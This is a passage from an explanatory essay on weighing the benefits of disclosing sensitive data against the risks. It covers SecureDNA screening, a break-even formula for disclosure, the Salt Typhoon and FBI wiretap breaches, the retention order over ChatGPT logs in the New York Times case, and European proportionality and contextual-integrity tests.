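Baum and colleagues tested the system on more than 67 million base pairs of DNA from real orders in the United States, Europe and China. It denied 0.41% of the sequences and flagged another 0.91% without denying them. The team found no random false alarms, since every denied sequence was closely related to a listed hazard. But many of the customers presumably had good reasons for their orders. An approved laboratory can avoid a denial by attaching a digital permit from its biosafety officer. The team expected the system to deny fewer than 100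 orders a day worldwide at first.

SecureDNA avoids the problem that edited pictures cause for private matching. Its designers predict variations of a hazard and add them to the list in advance, so the system only has to look for exact matches, which makes it very cheap to run. Baum and colleagues estimated that $50,000 of central hardware could screen all the DNA that manufacturers would make worldwide over the following five years.

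The cryptography does not protect the list if someone can get around the limit on queries. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romano and colleagues, 2025) found that the key servers and the database could not verify which manufacturer was contacting them. Under some conditions, an attacker could pose as an honest manufacturer and make more queries than the limit allowed. SecureDNA fixed this in a later version. Its team also told the researchers that it monitors for unusual activity, a defence that was missing from the system's published description.

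SecureDNA's team was less worried about the list than the researchers were, because most known hazards are already described in public. Every entry in the 2024 paper's database was a publicly known hazard. Secrecy matters more for newly discovered hazards, which scientists could add without announcing them. The more immediate benefit is probably the privacy of orders, since manufacturers are more likely to adopt screening if it doesn't expose their customers' work.

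### A narrow question and a go-between

Epoch, the NNSA and SecureDNA each protect a secret by agreeing on a narrow question about it. Epoch reports how many held-out problems a model solved, the NNSA says whether the classifier labelled a prompt correctly, and SecureDNA reports whether an order matches the list. Because the answers are limited, each side can judge beforehand how much it will reveal. But a narrow question can miss a problem nobody thought to ask about. Epoch, for example, counted correct answers for over a year using a faulty answer key.

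Each arrangement also needs a go-between. Epoch controls OpenAI's access to the held-out solutions, though its independence is open to question because OpenAI paid for the test. In the nuclear project, NNSA staff who knew the secrets and had tested Claude decided what Anthropic could see. SecureDNA's go-between is a set of key servers that use cryptography. Because the key is split, customers don't have to trust any single operator.

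The owner of a secret test could apply this last idea without cryptography by dividing the questions among several organisations, each of which would test models separately. A leak at one organisation would then spoil only part of the test, and an unusually high score on that part could reveal the leak.

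## When the added exposure outweighs the protection

Splitting a secret test among several organisations limits the damage from a leak, but some risk remains, as with most designs that disclose less. People still have to decide whether the protection is worth that risk. A short formula can help, though it omits several factors that can change the answer.

### A break-even rule

Disclosure pays if, in an average year, it prevents more harm than it causes:

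p × r × H > q × L

Here p is the chance each year that the harm will happen without the measure, r is the share of the harm that the measure prevents, and H is the cost of the harm. On the other side, q is the added chance each year that someone will misuse the disclosed data, and L is the cost of that misuse. H and L can be in money or any other unit, as long as both use the same one. Dividing by L gives the break-even value of q, which is the highest risk of misuse a person should accept:

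q* = p × r × H / L

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a damaging deepfake does 10 units of harm to its victim, YouTube's face search prevents 30% of that harm, and misuse of the selfie and ID does 20 units of harm. A public figure has a 2% chance each year of suffering such a deepfake, and an ordinary user has a 0.01% chance.

| | Public figure | Ordinary user |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a damaging deepfake each year (p) | 2% | 0.01% |
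| Average harm prevented each year (p × r × H) | 0.06 units | 0.0003 units |
| Highest acceptable risk of misuse (q*) if L = 20 | 0.3% | 0.0015% |
| Highest acceptable risk of misuse (q*) if L = 5 | 1.2% | 0.006% |

If the real risk of misuse is 0.1% a year, the public figure should enrol and the ordinary user should not. If YouTube did not store the ID, and this reduced the harm from misuse from 20 units to 5, both limits would quadruple, but the ordinary user's would still be far below 0.1%.

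Nobody knows the true numbers, but we can calculate how wrong a guess would have to be to change the decision. With L at 20, the ordinary user's chance of suffering a deepfake would have to be about 67 times higher than assumed for enrolling to be worthwhile. The case for the public figure enrolling is much less secure. If the search prevented only 10% of the harm instead of 30%, the limit would fall to 0.1%, which is exactly the assumed risk. The few removal requests that YouTube has reported are consistent with the search preventing as little as 10%.

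A person's p can also change quickly. If a former partner threatens to post fakes of an ordinary user, p might jump to 50%, which would raise the limit to 7.5%. Most people can therefore reasonably wait until they have a reason to worry. Waiting has a drawback, though, because YouTube searches only new videos.

### Large collections attract attackers

In the example, q is constant, but in reality it probably rises as more people enrol, because a larger registry is worth more to thieves. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that breaking into a registry costs $200,000 and thieves can sell each record for $1. They would lose money on a registry of 50,000 people but make a large profit from one of 3 million. Each person who enrols therefore adds a little to everyone else's risk, and has no selfish reason to consider this.

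Even a small collection can be very attractive to thieves or spies. A thief needs only one copy of a model's weights, and a spy may want only a few names. A 1994 law, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, requires American phone companies to be able to carry out court-ordered wiretaps. These wiretaps help protect the public, but they also leave the companies holding the names of people the government is watching.

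In 2024 US officials disclosed that hackers had obtained some of this information by breaking into several phone companies. The FBI and CISA (2024), the US cybersecurity agency, reported that the hackers, a suspected Chinese group known as Salt Typhoon, had stolen customers' call records and accessed the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. They had also copied information covered by court-ordered requests from law enforcement. If the copied information included the names of people under surveillance, China could have learned which of its spies the FBI had discovered.

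Nine years earlier, 15 computer scientists and security experts had warned about this sort of danger in *Keys Under Doormats* (Neumann, 2015). Political and police leaders in the United States and Britain wanted technology companies to guarantee them access to encrypted data. The experts objected that this would create "concentrated targets", because anyone who stole the keys would have the same access as the police. They pointed out that Chinese hackers had already broken into Google and looked through its database of surveillance targets.

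Neumann and colleagues also explained why guaranteed access would be hard to secure. Some systems delete each encryption key immediately after use, so someone who steals one key can't read earlier or later messages. Guaranteed access would mean giving up this protection. The police also wanted data quickly, which would make it impractical to store the keys offline or split them among several holders. Speed would matter less in an escrow scheme for AI users' names, since the company can suspend an account before the name is released.

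Salt Typhoon supports the warning, but less clearly than early news reports suggested. Officials told reporters that the wiretap system was only "one of several targets", according to The Record's *FBI, CISA say Chinese hackers are still lurking in US telecom systems*. The hackers also took a huge number of call records, which phone companies would keep for billing even if wiretaps did not exist. The wiretap law's added exposure was therefore only part of the loss. Anyone judging the law has to weigh that part against the crimes wiretaps help to solve, and Neumann and colleagues did not object to lawful surveillance itself.

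The FBI holds similar information, so there is a second place to steal it from. In February 2026 the bureau began investigating a breach of the networks it uses to manage wiretaps, according to Insurance Journal's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026). The affected system contained surveillance data and personal details of people under investigation. The intruders got around the FBI's defences by using the infrastructure of a commercial internet provider's vendor. In its notice to Congress, the Justice Department did not say who they were or what they had taken.

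People who want to estimate q usually have to rely on organisations that may prefer to keep their weaknesses quiet. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) describes a 2022 report, commissioned by CISA, that found "major structural vulnerabilities" in American phone networks. CISA withheld it from the public for four years. Senator Ron Wyden argues that publishing it would have given Congress time to impose security standards that could have prevented the Salt Typhoon intrusions. It is hard to know whether he is right. Former officials told Gallagher that the hackers used SS7, an obscure phone protocol the report had identified as a weakness, for some early reconnaissance but did not get in through it. But publication would at least have given customers a better idea of the risk.

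After the intrusions, officials advised government employees to use encrypted services for calls and texts, according to Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* (2024). If two people encrypt a conversation so that only they can read it, the phone company has no readable copy for a hacker to steal. Some company may still have a record of who contacted whom.

A dangerous collection can also build up without anyone planning it, as Discord's did when users attached their IDs to support requests. The collection's q was probably never zero, but nobody had a reason to estimate it until the theft.

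### Harm that lasts longer than the protection

The formula compares a year of protection with a year of risk, which works only if both end at the same time. Suppose the public figure in the example uses the search for one year, and the company then keeps the data for three more. The search prevents an average of 0.06 units of harm that year. Over all four years, a 0.1% yearly risk of 20 units of harm adds an average of 0.08 units, so enrolling no longer reduces harm overall.

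YouTube users can avoid this by turning the tool off, but someone who loses interest in YouTube will probably not think to. Once they stop reviewing matches, they get little protection, while YouTube may keep their data for years.

Deletion doesn't help if a thief already has a copy. Since people can't replace their faces after a theft, L has to include misuse many years later, perhaps with technology that doesn't exist yet.

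A court can also stop a company from deleting data. OpenAI normally erases a ChatGPT conversation within 30 days of the user deleting it. In December 2023 The New York Times sued OpenAI for training its models on the newspaper's articles without permission, and other news organisations later joined the case. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence of how it used their work.

In January 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, refused to make OpenAI preserve everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the conversations that users wanted to delete. By May OpenAI still had not said it would do so without a court order. Wang then ordered the company to keep all the output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

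The senior judge in the case, Sidney Stein, left the order in place in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he considered it a "permissible inference" that some people would delete conversations because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. Some may have done so, but the order also preserved deleted questions about illness or divorce.

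OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on September 26, 2025, according to *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (OpenAI, 2025). That October, it was still storing some data from April to September because the newspaper continued to demand it, but said it would not hand this data over at that time. The preservation order did not affect some business customers, because they had an arrangement under which OpenAI never stored their conversations.

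### From OpenAI's servers to the newspapers' experts

The two sides also fought over which retained conversations OpenAI had to hand over. National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) reports that the news organisations first asked for 120 million, then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. In October 2025 OpenAI proposed instead to search the 20 million and hand over only the conversations involving the plaintiffs' work. Wang rejected this, and Stein upheld the decision on January 5, 2026.

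Stein accepted that users had sincere privacy interests but thought three safeguards protected them well enough. The sample was a small part of tens of billions of logs, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a court order restricted how the plaintiffs could use the material. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to remove identifying details from two more sets, of 78 million and 10 million logs, and hand them over, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog about AI copyright cases. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) explains that these logs dated from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating protected text. With the first sample, the total came to 108 million, not far short of the original request.

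With names removed and access restricted, the added risk is probably small for most of the people who wrote these conversations. But removing a name does little to protect someone who has described an unusual job, a small town and a rare disease in the same conversation. Most users also could not have foreseen that newspapers' experts might study what they typed.

OpenAI also had its own reason to resist, because the logs could help its opponents win. In July 2026 the news organisations accused OpenAI of hiding and destroying evidence and asked the court to punish it. OpenAI called the allegations false and accused the organisations of trying to "invade the privacy of people who have nothing to do with this case" (AsiaOne, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026). The main copyright question was still undecided in early November (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government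 included, against New York Times*, 2026).

OpenAI can be right about the danger to privacy even if it created much of that danger. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* cites Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, who said that a company that really cared about privacy would not collect so much data. AI companies have some good reasons to keep conversations, such as studying attempts to get around their safeguards. But a court could order a company to preserve conversations kept for safety just as it could any others.

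### When other people bear the risk

In the examples so far, the same person stood to gain and to lose. In the copyright case, however, the news organisations gained evidence while ChatGPT's users bore the risk. Identity checks for AI models also benefit one party while putting another at risk.

We can still use the formula to compare the totals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that checking a million users' passports causes each user an average of 0.02 units of harm a year, or 20,000 units altogether, and prevents 30,000 units of harm to other people. The check prevents more harm than it causes, but a user who gets no benefit from it is still worse off. Societies often accept such trades, as when they search every airline passenger to stop a few attackers. But the total doesn't show whether the burden is fair, because it would be the same if all the risk fell on refugees or people with unpopular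 opinions.

The company that requires the check may lose little if thieves steal the passports, so it has a weak reason to collect less. Laws can strengthen that reason by making companies pay when they mishandle data, as Illinois does for face scans.

People may also disclose something because refusing would harm them more. Suppose a company will close the ordinary user's account unless they submit a face scan, and closing it would cause them a loss of 0.05 units. The scan exposes them to an average loss of 0.02 units and gives them only 0.0003 units of protection, but they will sensibly submit it to keep the account. High participation is therefore poor evidence that a measure protects people well.

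Phone customers had even less choice about the wiretap system, since the law applies to phone companies generally, so switching to a competitor would not have helped. Stein distinguished ChatGPT's users from people whose calls someone had secretly recorded, because the users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI. This is a real difference, but the users had not volunteered to send their messages to the newspapers. During the preservation order, people with free accounts also had no setting that would make OpenAI delete a conversation, while large business customers were exempt.

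### Proportionality

European courts and regulators usually judge intrusions on privacy by asking whether they are proportionate, rather than applying a formula. The measure must have a legitimate aim and help to achieve it. It must be necessary, meaning that no less intrusive measure would work as well, and its burden on people must not be excessive compared with its benefit. Article 52 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires proportionality when governments limit rights, and the GDPR requires organisations to assess it before they begin high-risk uses of personal data.

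The necessity question can rule out a design that passes the break-even rule. In the example with the public figure, enrolling prevents an average of 0.06 units of harm a year. It adds 0.02 units if YouTube stores the ID and 0.005 if it doesn't. Both designs prevent more harm than they add, so both pass the break-even rule. But if the search works as well without a stored ID, storing it is unnecessary and fails the European test. Someone using the formula could reach the same answer by comparing every available design and choosing the one with the largest net benefit.

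A less intrusive measure is a reason to reject the original only if it is nearly as effective. OpenAI's keyword search would have exposed far fewer conversations, but Wang thought the conversations it left out mattered too. They could show whether ChatGPT's answers compete with journalism in general, even when those answers don't reproduce an article. Her reasoning came from American rules on evidence, but a European judge would have had to consider the same point.

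A measure can also fail the proportionality test because it covers too many people. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a law that made phone and internet companies keep records of almost everyone's communications for six months to two years. The court accepted that the records could help fight serious crime, but objected that the law covered people with no connection to crime and did too little to limit officials' access to them. Someone using the formula might have approved the law if they thought misuse of the records was unlikely enough.

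The weakness of proportionality is that judges can disagree about what counts as excessive and have no common unit for comparing privacy with safety. The formula at least requires people to state their guesses, so others can say which one they dispute.

### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed another test, contextual integrity, in 2004. On this view, privacy means that information moves in ways that fit the setting in which people shared it, not that it stays secret. A patient who tells a doctor about an illness expects the doctor to consult a specialist, but not to tell the patient's employer.

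Applying the test means identifying who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind it is, and on what terms it is shared, then comparing these with the accepted norms of the setting. Nissenbaum presumes that a new practice is wrong if it breaks those norms, but the presumption can be overturned if the practice serves the purposes of the setting better. For example, a hospital that starts sending records electronically changes an old practice but may treat patients better as a result.

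In the case of the ChatGPT logs, Stein reasoned that users had a weaker claim to privacy because they had chosen to send their messages to OpenAI. Under contextual integrity, however, the recipient matters, and sharing something with one recipient doesn't make it appropriate to share with every other. But courts have long been able to order companies to produce private records, including medical ones, so disclosure under court supervision is an accepted practice too. The norms for chatbots are still unsettled. Some people use ChatGPT like a search engine and others like a therapist, and they would reasonably expect different treatment.

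### Where the tests disagree

The formula and the other tests lead to different conclusions about a trial at a Swedish school. The school, in the municipality of Skellefteå, used face recognition to record the attendance of 22 pupils for about three weeks. It kept the data on a computer with no internet connection, in a locked cupboard. The risk of theft was tiny, so by the break-even rule even a small saving in teachers' time could have justified the trial.

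In 2019 Sweden's data protection authority fined the municipality 200,000 kronor. It found the trial disproportionate because the school could take attendance in less intrusive ways. The families had consented, but the authority did not accept their consent as a legal basis because pupils depend on their school and could not freely refuse. Contextual integrity supports a similar objection. Pupils expect a teacher to look around the room and note who is missing, but they don't expect a camera to measure their faces.

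The authority had good reason to consider where the practice might lead, even if, as a defender of the formula could reply, nobody was harmed and the fine prevented a useful experiment. The risk was low because the trial was small, and an estimate for its 22 pupils would leave out the effects of wider use. If every school in Sweden had copied the trial, the country would have had face templates for most of its children, and some schools would have stored them much less carefully.

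The disagreement can also run the other way, when an arrangement respects someone's privacy rights but exposes them to more expected harm than it prevents. An ordinary adult who enrols in YouTube's face search does so freely, for a stated purpose, and sends the scan to the company they expect to receive it. Contextual integrity gives little reason to object, and if YouTube keeps only what the search needs, a regulator might well find the arrangement proportionate. But with the invented numbers above, that person takes on about 67 times as much expected harm as the search prevents.
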